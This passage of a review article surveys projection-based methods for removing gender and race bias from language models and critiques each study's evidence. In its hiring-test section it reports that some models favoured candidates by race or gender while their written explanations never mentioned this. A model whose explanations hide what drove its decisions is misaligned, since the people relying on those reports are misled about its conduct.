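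Dawkins and colleagues are wrong to describe their work as the first to project BERT's internal representations, and to cite Bhardwaj and colleagues as having edited only the final output. Bhardwaj and colleagues projected at every layer, as did Liang, Dufter and Schütze. Dev and colleagues had already projected the input embeddings. Dawkins and colleagues do seem to be the first to project the queries, keys and values.

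The layers that Dawkins and colleagues skipped may matter most. When Liang, Dufter and Schütze edited one layer of the smaller BERT at a time, layers 7 to 10 had the strongest effect. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's probe showed a compatible pattern, with early layers suppressing gender information and later layers amplifying it.

### Training with the projection in place

The input-embedding experiment suggests that a model should be trained with the projection already in place. Yifei and colleagues tested this with CI-BERT, which has a conceptor after every layer, by comparing average absolute SEAT scores with and without further training.

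| Version of BERT | SEAT |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.620 |
| Conceptor on the final output only | 0.311 |
| Conceptors after every layer, no further training | 0.336 |
| Conceptors after every layer, further training | 0.280 |
| Weights from that training, conceptors taken out | 0.592 |

Adding conceptors to the inner layers of an already trained model did slightly worse than editing only its output. Further training turned this into a small advantage, but only while the conceptors stayed in place, because BERT's weights had adapted to them without losing much of their own bias. The 0.280 is the lowest point on a curve that fluctuated and then rose again as training continued. The 0.311 is also flattering, because the researchers chose the text, word list and filter that gave the best SEAT score.

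The more interesting result comes from WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two occupations. The pronoun fits the occupation's stereotype in half of the sentences and goes against it in the rest. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

| Version | "He", fits | "He", doesn't fit | "She", fits | "She", doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BERT | 66.4 | 58.9 | 31.8 | 17.0 |
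| Conceptor on the final output | 69.5 | 48.1 | 52.8 | 20.1 |
| Every layer, further training | 41.0 | 39.3 | 57.6 | 56.6 |

Editing only the output halved the SEAT score but raised the average gap between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that don't from 11.2 to 27.0 points. Yifei and colleagues consider this acceptable because the gap between male and female pronouns shrank from 38.3 to 22.3 points, and one gap tends to grow when the other shrinks. For a user worried about stereotypes, it is a clear failure. With conceptors in every layer and further training, the stereotype gap nearly disappeared. It was 1.4 points when calculated from the F1 scores, although the paper prints 4.1. The pronoun gap was 17.0 points but now favoured "she", and the average GLUE score fell from 77.7 to 76.7. This version changed where the projection was applied and also added training, so the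 improvement could come from either.

In *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) put the projection into the training objective instead, so the finished model needs no extra step. They average the hidden states of each gendered word over many sentences, separately for each layer. Fine-tuning then penalises the squared dot product between these averages and the hidden states of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". A second penalty keeps the model's vectors for sentences with gendered words close to the originals. Kaneko and colleagues later included this method in their comparison of 28 models.

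Like a conceptor, the first penalty can remove more than gender. A vector at right angles to both "she" and "he" has no component in the direction they share, so "nurse" would also lose what it has in common with them as words for people.

Kaneko and Bollegala tested the method on five encoders. As a control, they repeated the fine-tuning with the gendered and neutral words shuffled together. The SEAT columns show the average absolute value across three tests, and the task columns show the average across five GLUE tasks.

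| Model | SEAT before | After | After, shuffled words | Tasks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 75.8 | 74.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 80.6 | 68.7 |
| ALBERT | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 79.2 | 67.5 |
| DistilBERT | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| ELECTRA | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 72.0 | 73.6 |

SEAT bias scores fell most in RoBERTa and ALBERT, the two models that the fine-tuning damaged. RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews dropped from 93.8% to 78.1%. Damage can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning with shuffled words hurt both models about as much but lowered their SEAT scores far less. For BERT, though, the shuffled words worked almost as well as the right ones. The researchers also tuned the method on development data for one of the three SEAT tests.

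They conclude that one should debias all layers, not just the first or last. The evidence for this is stronger for ALBERT than for BERT. ALBERT's average SEAT score across all layers was 0.39 after fine-tuning every layer, 0.67 after fine-tuning only the last and 0.79 after fine-tuning only the first. BERT's averages, in the same order, were 0.38, 0.38 and 0.41.

Kaneko and Bollegala also ran the occupation inference test on BERT, comparing their method with the input-embedding projection from Dev and colleagues.

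| Method | Average probability of neutral | Neutral most likely | Neutral above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.823 | 96.4% | 83.2% |
| Input-embedding projection | 0.855 | 97.3% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 0.878 | 96.8% | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuning, shuffled words | 0.858 | 96.4% | 87.0% |

Their method came out ahead on two of the three measures, but the shuffled version achieved more than half the gain. The first row matters more, because unmodified BERT chose "neutral" 96.4% of the time here but only 39.7% in the original study. The main known difference between the studies is that Kaneko and Bollegala trained the model on MNLI, a more varied collection of inference questions, although they also regenerated the test sentences. If the training data explain most of the gap, choosing better data improves results on this test far more than any projection has.

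### Do a few attention heads carry the bias?

If particular attention heads are responsible for the bias, projecting only those heads would be a smaller edit. Liang, Dufter and Schütze projected one head at a time and concluded that no single head is responsible, because the he–she gap always stayed between 1.0 and 1.4. But the gap in the unmodified model was 1.98, so either this experiment had a different baseline or projecting any one head reduced the gap considerably. The numbers therefore don't clearly support the conclusion.

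Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, came closer to finding such heads. They multiplied each head's output by a number that is normally 1, and scored the head by how the absolute SEAT effect would change if that number changed slightly. Most of BERT's 144 heads scored near zero, but a few stood out, and these were spread over all the layers. The heads with positive scores also reacted more when "women are emotional" became "men are emotional". Switching off a small set of the highest-scoring heads reduced measured bias with little harm to language modelling. The calculation holds only for small changes, so it can miss heads that compensate for one another.

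Switching off an attention head also removes its other functions. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, therefore removes only certain directions from the outputs of selected heads. The method, ROBIN, ranks heads by how strongly the model's loss depends on their attention weights in WinoBias sentences with "he" and "she" swapped. For each of the top 20 heads, it then projects out the four directions in which the head's output changes most when the pronoun changes.

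The WinoBias gap in this study is the average absolute difference between the model's probabilities for the male and female pronouns, multiplied by 100. The table compares ROBIN with switching off 20 heads chosen by a similar ranking. Perplexities are comparable only between versions of the same model.

| Model | Gap: original | Heads off | ROBIN | Perplexity: original | Heads off | ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
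| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |

ROBIN narrowed the gap about as much as switching the heads off did in three models, and somewhat less in DistilGPT-2. It did much less damage in every model except BERT, where neither method did much harm. The rankings shared at least 15 of the 20 heads, so the difference probably comes from projecting the heads instead of deleting them. ROBIN made BERT about 8% slower.

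A smaller WinoBias gap doesn't necessarily mean that BERT became less biased. The gap is the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she", so it can shrink just because the model becomes less sure that a pronoun belongs there. If those probabilities fell from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.05, the gap would halve, but "he" would still be six times as likely as "she". The gap also doesn't measure whether the model links a pronoun to the right occupation, which is what the WinoBias dataset was built to test.

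Jahan also used the same WinoBias pairs to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result, and says that a full evaluation needs separate data for each step. The only check on other data was StereoSet, where scores moved towards neutral for some models and categories and away from it for others. BERT's overall score rose from 54.75% to 55.75%, slightly further from the ideal 50%. StereoSet is a poor measure of bias, but without other tests the study has no evidence that the debiasing works on sentences other than those used to develop it.

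### Beyond English

Multilingual models represent different languages in a shared space, so a direction learned in English might work in other languages. Liang, Dufter and Schütze computed directions from English text in multilingual BERT and applied them to 302 Chinese occupation sentences. The he–she gap fell from 1.39 to 1.22, so the more likely pronoun was still 3.4 times as probable as the other, down from 4.0. The combined probability of the two pronouns dropped from 0.31 to 0.17, which suggests the model became worse at recognising that the blank needed a pronoun.

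Translation only partly explains the weak result. In the same model, the gap for English sentences fell by only 20%, from 1.66 to 1.33, compared with 82% in English-only BERT. A method that works well in one encoder can therefore have little effect in a similar one, even in the language used to find the direction.

The Dutch word "zij" means both "she" and "they", so pairing it with "hij" ("he") is a poor way to estimate a gender direction. *Is She Even Relevant?* therefore estimated the direction by training a linear classifier on thousands of gendered words in natural sentences. The researchers trained a Dutch BERT from scratch and saved copies of it during training. Gender became clearly separable around the 20th pass through the training data and was spread over many dimensions.

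The researchers then looked at the vector for "loodgieter" ("plumber") in "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). Such vectors often stayed on the male side of the gender direction despite the female pronoun. If other encoders behave the same way, removing the gender direction from the vector for "plumber" would mostly remove a stereotype and lose little of the sentence's information about the person. The study covers one model and short template sentences, however. The model may also encode the pronoun along directions that the classifier didn't find, and projecting out the classifier's direction would leave that information in place.

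## Does projection inside the network reduce bias in large generative models?

Projection inside the network reduces bias in at least one task. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed most of the bias from the hiring decisions of four generative models by editing hidden states along gender and race directions. These open-weight models have 12 to 27 billion parameters, far more than BERT or the GPT-2 on which Jahan tested ROBIN. The method moves the hidden state's component along each direction to a midpoint between two groups instead of setting it to zero. Studies that subtracted the whole component had mixed results, and there is little evidence on whether projection reduces gender stereotypes in free text.

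### The hiring test

Karvonen and Marks gave the models 111 real CVs from IT workers and asked for a yes or no on whether to interview each candidate. Each CV appeared with names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman, so a gap in interview rates between groups could only come from those cues. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

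With simple prompts, the average gaps were at most about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B's interview rate was 11.6 percentage points higher for Black candidates than for White candidates with the same CVs. Whenever a substantial gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. In three commercial models, deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text didn't remove the gap.

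Those commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with Meta's text. The researchers then asked for a short explanation before the answer. For this test they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly every candidate when told to be selective, with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gaps were smaller, but they grew again when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, so an employer who read them would not have noticed the bias. The same was true of Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations in a separate test, even for 63 CVs on which its decision changed with the candidate's identity.

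### Moving the component to a midpoint

The method, affine editing, takes its directions from a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios, not from the CVs. For gender, it works as follows:

1. Run the scenarios through the model and, at each layer, average the hidden states of all tokens separately for the female and male versions. Call the averages m_F and m_M.
2. Subtract m_M from m_F, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
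3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along u: b = ½(m_F·u + m_M·u).
4. When the model reads a CV, replace every token's hidden state h at every layer with h' = h − (h·u − b)u.

The method does the same for race and subtracts both terms at once.

Suppose the averages are (12, 7) for women and (8, 1) for men, and the coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The difference is (4, 6), which becomes (4, 3) after scaling. Dividing by its length, 5, gives u = (0.8, 0.6). The unscaled averages have components along u of 13.8 for women and 7.0 for men, and the midpoint is 10.4.

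| Edit | Women's average | Men's average | Distance moved by women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (12, 7) | (8, 1) | – |
| Component set to zero | (0.96, −1.28) | (2.4, −3.2) | 13.8 / 7.0 |
| Component set to the midpoint | (9.28, 4.96) | (10.72, 3.04) | 3.4 / 3.4 |

Both edits leave the same difference between the groups, but the midpoint edit makes much smaller changes. In preliminary experiments, setting the components to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the failure is related to Gemma-3's unusually large hidden states.

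After either edit, the two averages still differ by (−1.44, 1.92), a third of the original distance. The scaling tilts u away from the line joining the averages, so subtracting along u can't remove the whole difference. Affine editing in this form therefore doesn't achieve linear erasure, and a linear classifier could still use the difference that remains. Karvonen and Marks aim to make decisions fair rather than to delete the concept of gender.

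Step 4 can be written as h' = h − (h·u)u + bu, which is the neutralising step of hard debias with a constant added. The constant is new, because neutralising in hard debias always sets the component along u to zero. Affine editing has no equalising step and no list of exempt words, so it also edits "she" and "he". Using group averages instead of matched pairs goes back to Dev and Phillips, who averaged over names in 2019, and the BERT studies had already projected at every layer.

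### Results for gender and for race

The table shows the gaps in interview rates before and after affine editing, calculated from the published rates and averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. Positive numbers mean higher rates for women or Black candidates, and negative numbers mean higher rates for men or White candidates. The General Motors prompts included the instruction to accept only the top 10%.

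| Model | Gender, Meta | Race, Meta | Gender, General Motors | Race, General Motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.8 → 2.4 | 11.6 → −0.6 | 3.5 → 0.7 | 5.7 → 0.2 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.3 → −0.5 | 2.1 → −0.5 | 3.3 → 0.0 | 5.3 → 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.0 → 1.1 | 3.8 → 0.5 | 1.6 → 0.9 | 2.5 → 0.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 2.6 → 0.7 | 10.3 → 0.2 | 3.5 → −1.0 | 5.3 → −0.6 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias is typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. These figures hold for the averages, in which opposite biases can cancel out. With one anti-bias instruction and Meta's text, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 percentage points, or 12 of the 222 CVs shown for each gender. With another instruction, it favoured men by 3.2 points.

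The method worked less well for gender than for race. With Meta's text, it removed about 95% of Mistral's racial gap but only 65% of its gender gap. Because the race and gender edits always ran together, the results don't show how much the gender edit alone would reduce bias.

GPT-4o had the largest average gender gap. When it had to explain its decisions and be selective, it favoured women by 7.8 points and Black candidates by 4.6. The researchers could not use affine editing on it because the method requires access to a model's hidden states, which outside researchers don't have for commercial models.

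### Side effects and indirect clues

The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 and 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B. Gemma-3 12B's accuracy fell 3.7 points, from 73.2% to 69.5%.

Gemma-3 12B also became more lenient. With Meta's text, it selected 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates for interview before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but the gap could have been closed without raising both groups above 59%. With General Motors' text and one of the instructions, the overall interview rate rose from 56% to 80%, although the prompt specified only the top tenth. Mistral instead became stricter, selecting about 33% of both groups, close to its earlier rate for White candidates. An employer would therefore need to check how many people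 an edited model accepts as well as whether it treats groups equally.

A further test replaced the names with a line about membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black, signalled Black candidates, while Georgetown and Emory signalled White candidates. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates, Gemma-3 12B by 2.1 points and Mistral by 1.0. The race direction came from scenarios that don't involve these colleges, so it seems to capture more than particular names. However, the colleges may also differ in prestige, and Morehouse is a men's college, so they don't signal race alone. There was no equivalent test for gender.

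### Full projection in other chat models

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, tested a method closer to hard debias on eight chat models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. They subtracted the whole component along one gender direction from every token, but at only one layer. To find the direction, they asked each model which gender a sentence described. They then averaged the hidden states for "female" and "male" answers separately, weighting confident answers more heavily, and subtracted the average for neutral prompts from each.

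Their bias score is the typical gap between the model's probabilities for female and male words when it answers that question. It fell in every model, from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2-7B. However, about half the sentences kept any explicit gender words they had, such as "she", and a large gap is correct when a sentence contains such words. A score near zero therefore means the model can no longer report a gender stated in the text.

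The direction transferred to other tasks only after an adjustment. On a test where Qwen-1.8B filled in a pronoun, zero was the wrong neutral point, as it was for Gemma-3. Most sentences lay on the female side of zero, so the projection undercorrected those where the model was more likely to choose "he". The projection worked better after the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of a third of the test examples and made the edit 50% stronger.

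Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) report a less favourable result in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*. They projected out gender, race, religion and profession bias directions separately in ten models, either at the second-to-last layer or at the last five layers, making 40 runs for each version. The StereoSet stereotype score on the targeted bias fell in only 35% of runs with one layer and 42.5% with five, so random changes in the score would have done about as well.

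The failure may be partly due to how the directions were estimated. The paper describes running PCA on the differences between paired phrases such as "He is" and "She is", which loses the average gender difference if the software centres the data first. It also took the direction from the final layer and applied it at earlier layers, where gender may lie along a different direction. The experiment shows that hard debias can fail when adapted carelessly, but it is a poor test of whether a careful adaptation would work.

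### A race subspace tied to its prompt

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for a representation of race in Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They trained a subspace to control the model's decision rather than comparing averages. They took the part of one applicant's hidden state that lay in the subspace, put it into another applicant's, and adjusted the subspace until the model decided as if the second applicant had the first one's name. For Gemma, the best subspace had 500 dimensions, out of 2,048 in the hidden state.

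They then either projected the subspace out or replaced each applicant's component with the average over all races. The bias score is the standard deviation of the decisions across four races for the same qualifications, multiplied by 100 and averaged over applicants. It ranges from 0 to 50.

| Gemma 2B | Admissions: bias | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: bias | Hiring: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
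| Original | 13.5 | 55% | 8.6 | 64% |
| Race component averaged | 5.8 | 60% | 5.3 | 67% |
| Race subspace projected out | 2.6 | 63% | 0 | 0% |
| Random subspace projected out | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Projection made the hiring model reject everyone, which gives a perfect bias score. Removing 500 random dimensions had the same effect, so the number of dimensions removed probably mattered more than their connection to race. Affine editing changes one direction per attribute at each layer, which may be why it does less damage.

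A subspace trained on one version of the admissions prompt often failed on others. With the same profiles in a bulleted list instead of running text, averaging the race component cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. The subspace transferred better from admissions to hiring, lowering the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7, but projecting out a random subspace lowered it too, to 4.0. In LLaMA, the subspaces did not transfer meaningfully.

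Karvonen and Marks chose synthetic training scenarios partly to test whether their directions had this weakness, and the directions still worked on real CVs. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differed. They used different numbers of dimensions, and Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer of large models, while the other study edited the last token at one layer of small models.

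### Building the projection into the weights

Changing hidden states requires extra code whenever the model runs. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, avoid this with DAMA, which changes the weights of LLaMA models once. A feed-forward network ends by multiplying a vector by an output matrix W. DAMA replaces W with PW, where P is a projection, so the network's output has no component along the removed directions. Gender information from the attention heads or earlier layers stays in the running total.

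To find the directions, the method uses prompts about professions that "he" or "she" could continue. For each prompt, it searches for the feed-forward outputs that would make the model predict "he", "she" or "they". Partial least squares, a relative of PCA that looks for correlations between two sets of vectors, then finds the directions in the actual outputs that best predict these three. With those directions as the columns of B, the projection is:

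P = I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ

DAMA removes 256 directions from each of nine layers in the upper part of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Only the final subtraction comes from hard debias.

Limisiewicz and colleagues measured bias on professions that they had not used to find the directions. They fitted this equation to the model's predictions:

P("he") − P("she") = a_s × stereotype rating + a_f × definition rating + b

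The ratings come from Bolukbasi and colleagues and run from −1 (female) to 1 (male). "Lifeguard" has a definition rating of 0 and a stereotype rating of 0.6. An ideal edit would bring a_s to zero and leave a_f unchanged. The table's WinoBias column gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between sentences that fit a stereotype and those that go against it.

| LLaMA | Stereotype effect, a_s | Definition effect, a_f | WinoBias gap | StereoSet score | Perplexity |
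|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 40.3 → 31.5 | 71.9% → 69.3% | 26.1 → 28.9 |
| 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 35.7 → 31.1 | 71.4% → 68.6% | 19.8 → 21.0 |
| 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 36.0 → 26.7 | 68.4% → 65.7% | 20.5 → 19.6 |
| 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 35.7 → 27.2 | 69.5% → 67.1% | 19.5 → 20.1 |

In the smallest model, DAMA removed the stereotype effect, but it also removed almost nine tenths of the definition effect. Improvements were much smaller on WinoBias and StereoSet, which don't resemble the prompts used to find the directions. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights lowered the 7B model's StereoSet score further, to 62.9%, but nearly doubled its perplexity to 51.1. DAMA did little harm to general ability in most cases, although the 65B model's accuracy on easy science questions fell from 73.9% to 67.7%.

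### Switching off gender neurons

A feed-forward network also has intermediate units, or neurons, and setting one to zero is a projection along a single coordinate of the vector they form. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that respond most to feminine, masculine or gender-neutral sentences. They then asked the models to rewrite sentences in one of these forms with the neurons for the other two switched off.

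The effects on word choice were small. When Qwen was asked for feminine text, keeping only the feminine neurons raised the share of feminine words by 0.17 percentage points on the larger dataset. The largest gain for any target was 0.89 points, and for neutral text from Llama the share of neutral words fell by 0.31 points. Human ratings showed a larger effect. One annotator judged that 85% of ordinary rewrites had the requested gender, compared with 99% with neurons switched off, and the other's figures were 87% and 94%. They disagreed about whether the edit harmed meaning. One rated preservation at 100%, while the other's rating fell from 93% to 86%.

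This method makes finer distinctions than one based on a male–female direction because it treats neutral language as a separate category. But the test measures whether a model follows an instruction about wording, so it doesn't show whether the model would stop assuming that a nurse is a woman.

You and colleagues found most of these neurons in the first few layers, whereas DAMA edits later ones. The two are compatible, because when Limisiewicz and colleagues traced gender through LLaMA's feed-forward networks, they found strong effects both in the early layers, at the word for the profession, and in later layers, at the end of the prompt. They chose to edit the later layers because those seemed to carry less information about the gender that words have by definition. The early neurons may mainly respond to words such as "she" and "actress".

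### Free text and newer models

Cyberey and colleagues tested free-text answers by asking Qwen-1.8B what a person with a given first name does for a living in a particular industry. Before the edit, the job titles that differed most between women's and men's names included "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology, and "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. The recentred projection narrowed most of these gaps, and men's names more often got neutral titles such as "healthcare professional". This experiment tests a stereotype directly, but in only one small model.

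Simai and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B to write about the opposite gender, which is also different from removing a stereotype. A moderate version of their nonlinear edit eliminated every word they counted as a sign of the original gender, with little loss of fluency. When they simply matched the target gender's average, the model preferred words of the target gender 81% of the time, yet new classifiers recovered the original gender from its hidden states with 94% accuracy, up from 78% without the edit.

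Gender stereotypes persist in open models. *Guilt by Association* (2026) measured how 124 stereotyped concepts changed the probabilities of male and female words in four base models, including LLaMA 3.1 8B. Averaged over the models, at least 111 of the concepts shifted the probabilities in the stereotypical direction. The study did not test projection.

Bias in decisions is less predictable. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found equal mortgage approvals by race in Gemma-3 12B, one of the models that had favoured Black job candidates. However, adding the model's internal race difference back at sensitive layers could reverse its decisions. An edit can only be shown to reduce bias on a task where the unedited model is biased, and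 these results show that bias on one task doesn't carry over to another.

Affine editing along a direction estimated from names and pronouns may also leave the effect of gender-associated writing style in place. According to *It's How You Ask* (2026), linear classifiers could detect this style in Llama-3.2-3B with up to 99% accuracy, but the gender of a signed name with only 72%. The writing style affected the model's answers, while the names had no effect.

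## Can projection remove the stereotype and leave the meaning?

A model should represent gender in "She gave birth to me" but not in "The nurse arrived." Projection applied to every vector removes the gender component from both, and a list of exemptions like the one in hard debias can't cover every sentence. Several methods instead try to separate stereotypes from gender information that is part of the meaning. They usually preserve more of the meaning than plain projection does, but the separation is incomplete.

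*Don't Forget About Pronouns* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2022) distinguishes factual gender from stereotypical gender. A word has factual gender because of its grammar or meaning, as "she" and "king" do, or because it refers to someone whose gender the text reveals. Stereotypical gender is a word's association with one gender regardless of the facts. In "The nurse said he was tired", "nurse" is factually male but stereotypically female.

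### What plain projection also removes

"A matriarch sold a watch" implies "A woman sold a watch". *OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that an inference model built on GloVe gave this implication a probability of 97%. Projecting out the gender direction lowered the probability to 16% and made "neutral" the model's most likely answer.

Projection can also damage information about occupations, because the gender and occupation directions are usually not at right angles. In the following made-up example, gender runs along (1, 0) and occupation along (0.6, 0.8), with care work at the negative end and engineering at the positive end.

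| Word | Original | Gender direction removed | OSCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | (5, 0) | (0, 0) | (5, 0) |
| she | (−5, 0) | (0, 0) | (−5, 0) |
| engineer | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 5) |
| nurse | (−3, −4) | (0, −4) | (0, −5) |

Projection gives "he" and "she" the same vector and shortens the vectors for both job titles from 5 to 4. If a later part of the model still measures occupation along the original direction, the value for "engineer" falls from 5 to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The loss is greater when the angle between the gender and occupation directions is smaller.

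### Turning a direction instead of deleting it

OSCaR, short for Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification, makes the two directions perpendicular and deletes neither. It changes vectors only within the plane that contains both directions. Let θ be the angle between the directions, and φ the angle between a word and the gender direction. A word that lies between the two directions turns away from the gender direction by:

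rotation = (90° − θ) × φ/θ

In the example, θ is about 53°. "Engineer" lies on the occupation direction, so it turns by the full 37° and ends up at right angles to "he", which doesn't move. A word halfway between "he" and "engineer" turns by 18° and keeps about four fifths of its gender component. Similar formulas cover the rest of the plane.

In their experiments, Dev and colleagues instead kept the occupation direction fixed and turned the he–she direction. The two directions end up perpendicular whichever one is turned, but turning the he–she direction moves gendered words the most.

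They tested stereotypes with the occupation inference test, where the right answer is always "neutral". They also wrote two tests of factual gender, each with about 47,000 sentence pairs. For example, "The lady bought a bagel" should imply "The woman bought a bagel" and contradict "The man bought a bagel". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and correct answer | Unmodified | Projection | Hard debias | INLP | OSCaR |
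|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, neutral | 29.6 | 39.7 | 32.7 | 53.9 | 41.4 |
| GloVe, implies | 96.7 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 79.3 | 91.1 |
| GloVe, contradicts | 88.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 63.4 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa, neutral | 32.1 | 41.8 | 35.6 | 44.0 | 58.8 |
| RoBERTa, implies | 98.4 | 99.7 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.0 |
| RoBERTa, contradicts | 97.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 96.4 | 99.7 |

With GloVe, OSCaR reduced stereotypes slightly more than projection did and kept 4 to 5 points more of the factual answers, but it still lost 13 points on contradictions. INLP reduced stereotypes the most and also damaged factual gender the most.

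With RoBERTa, plain projection did no measurable harm to factual gender, so OSCaR had no damage to prevent. The researchers had edited only the input embeddings and then let fine-tuning change all the weights, so the model could have relearned that a lady is a woman. OSCaR's 17-point lead on stereotypes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison includes no random directions. In the earlier BERT version of this test, fine-tuning with a random direction removed shifted the result by 10 points.

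OSCaR needs no list of exempt words, but it does need a word list for each stereotype. *VERB* (2021), which describes a tool for visualising debiasing, notes that OSCaR makes the two concepts perpendicular overall but doesn't remove every association between their words. OSCaR changes vectors only within one plane, so the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found after hard debias would probably remain after OSCaR too.

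### Separate coordinates for fact and stereotype

Limisiewicz and Mareček looked for the two kinds of gender in different coordinates of BERT's hidden states. They first measured each noun's stereotype by how much the noun changes BERT's preference for "he" in a sentence with a masked pronoun:

b = log[P(he)/P(she)] with the noun visible − log[P(he)/P(she)] with the noun masked

Averaged over three encoders, b was −2.0 for "housekeeper" and 0.9 for "carpenter". A probe was then trained to rotate the hidden states into new coordinates and learn two weights for each. One set of weights predicts b from the change in the masked pronoun's hidden state when the noun appears. The other predicts the pronoun's gender from the change in the masked noun's hidden state when the pronoun appears. Most weights shrank to nearly zero, leaving between 18 and 80 coordinates for the stereotype, depending on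 the model.

The filter sets those coordinates to constants, which is equivalent to a projection plus a shift. A second version leaves unchanged any coordinate that matters more for factual gender. The next table gives results for the smaller BERT with only the last layer filtered. The first two columns show the typical size (root mean square) of b for neutral nouns such as "nurse" and gendered nouns such as "queen". The last two show how often BERT filled in the correct pronoun for a person, usually one named in the text.

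| Filter | b, neutral nouns | b, gendered nouns | Male pronouns | Female pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 2.49 | 75.2% | 71.2% |
| All stereotype coordinates | 0.37 | 1.71 | 73.3% | 53.1% |
| Sparing factual gender | 0.43 | 1.94 | 73.4% | 58.4% |

The sparing filter reduced the stereotype by 40% and factual gender by 22%, so it was only partly selective. The full filter lowered accuracy by 18 points on female pronouns but only 2 on male ones. BERT apparently defaults to "he" when it loses gender information, so removing that information doesn't make the model neutral. In ELECTRA, accuracy on female pronouns fell from 62% to 28% with the full filter but rose to 64% with the sparing one.

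There may have been little stereotype to remove. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) reproduced the bias scores for the smaller BERT and reported that the effect was small. The original study had not tested the effect's size or statistical significance.

### How far the two overlap in generative models

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) apply the idea to Llama models by extending DAMA, their method of building a projection into the weights. They prove that erasing the stereotype leaves factual gender unchanged if the two signals are independent given the hidden state and lie in perpendicular subspaces. They consider it unlikely that a real model meets both conditions, so their method keeps directions that carry much factual gender and very little stereotype.

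Few directions qualified to be spared. In each of twelve layers of Llama 2 13B, the edit erased about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender. The stereotype's effect on the model's choice of pronoun fell from 0.244 to 0.119, and the effect of a word's definition fell from 0.322 to 0.206. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the two effects shrank by similar amounts (45% and 40%), so sparing those directions made little difference.

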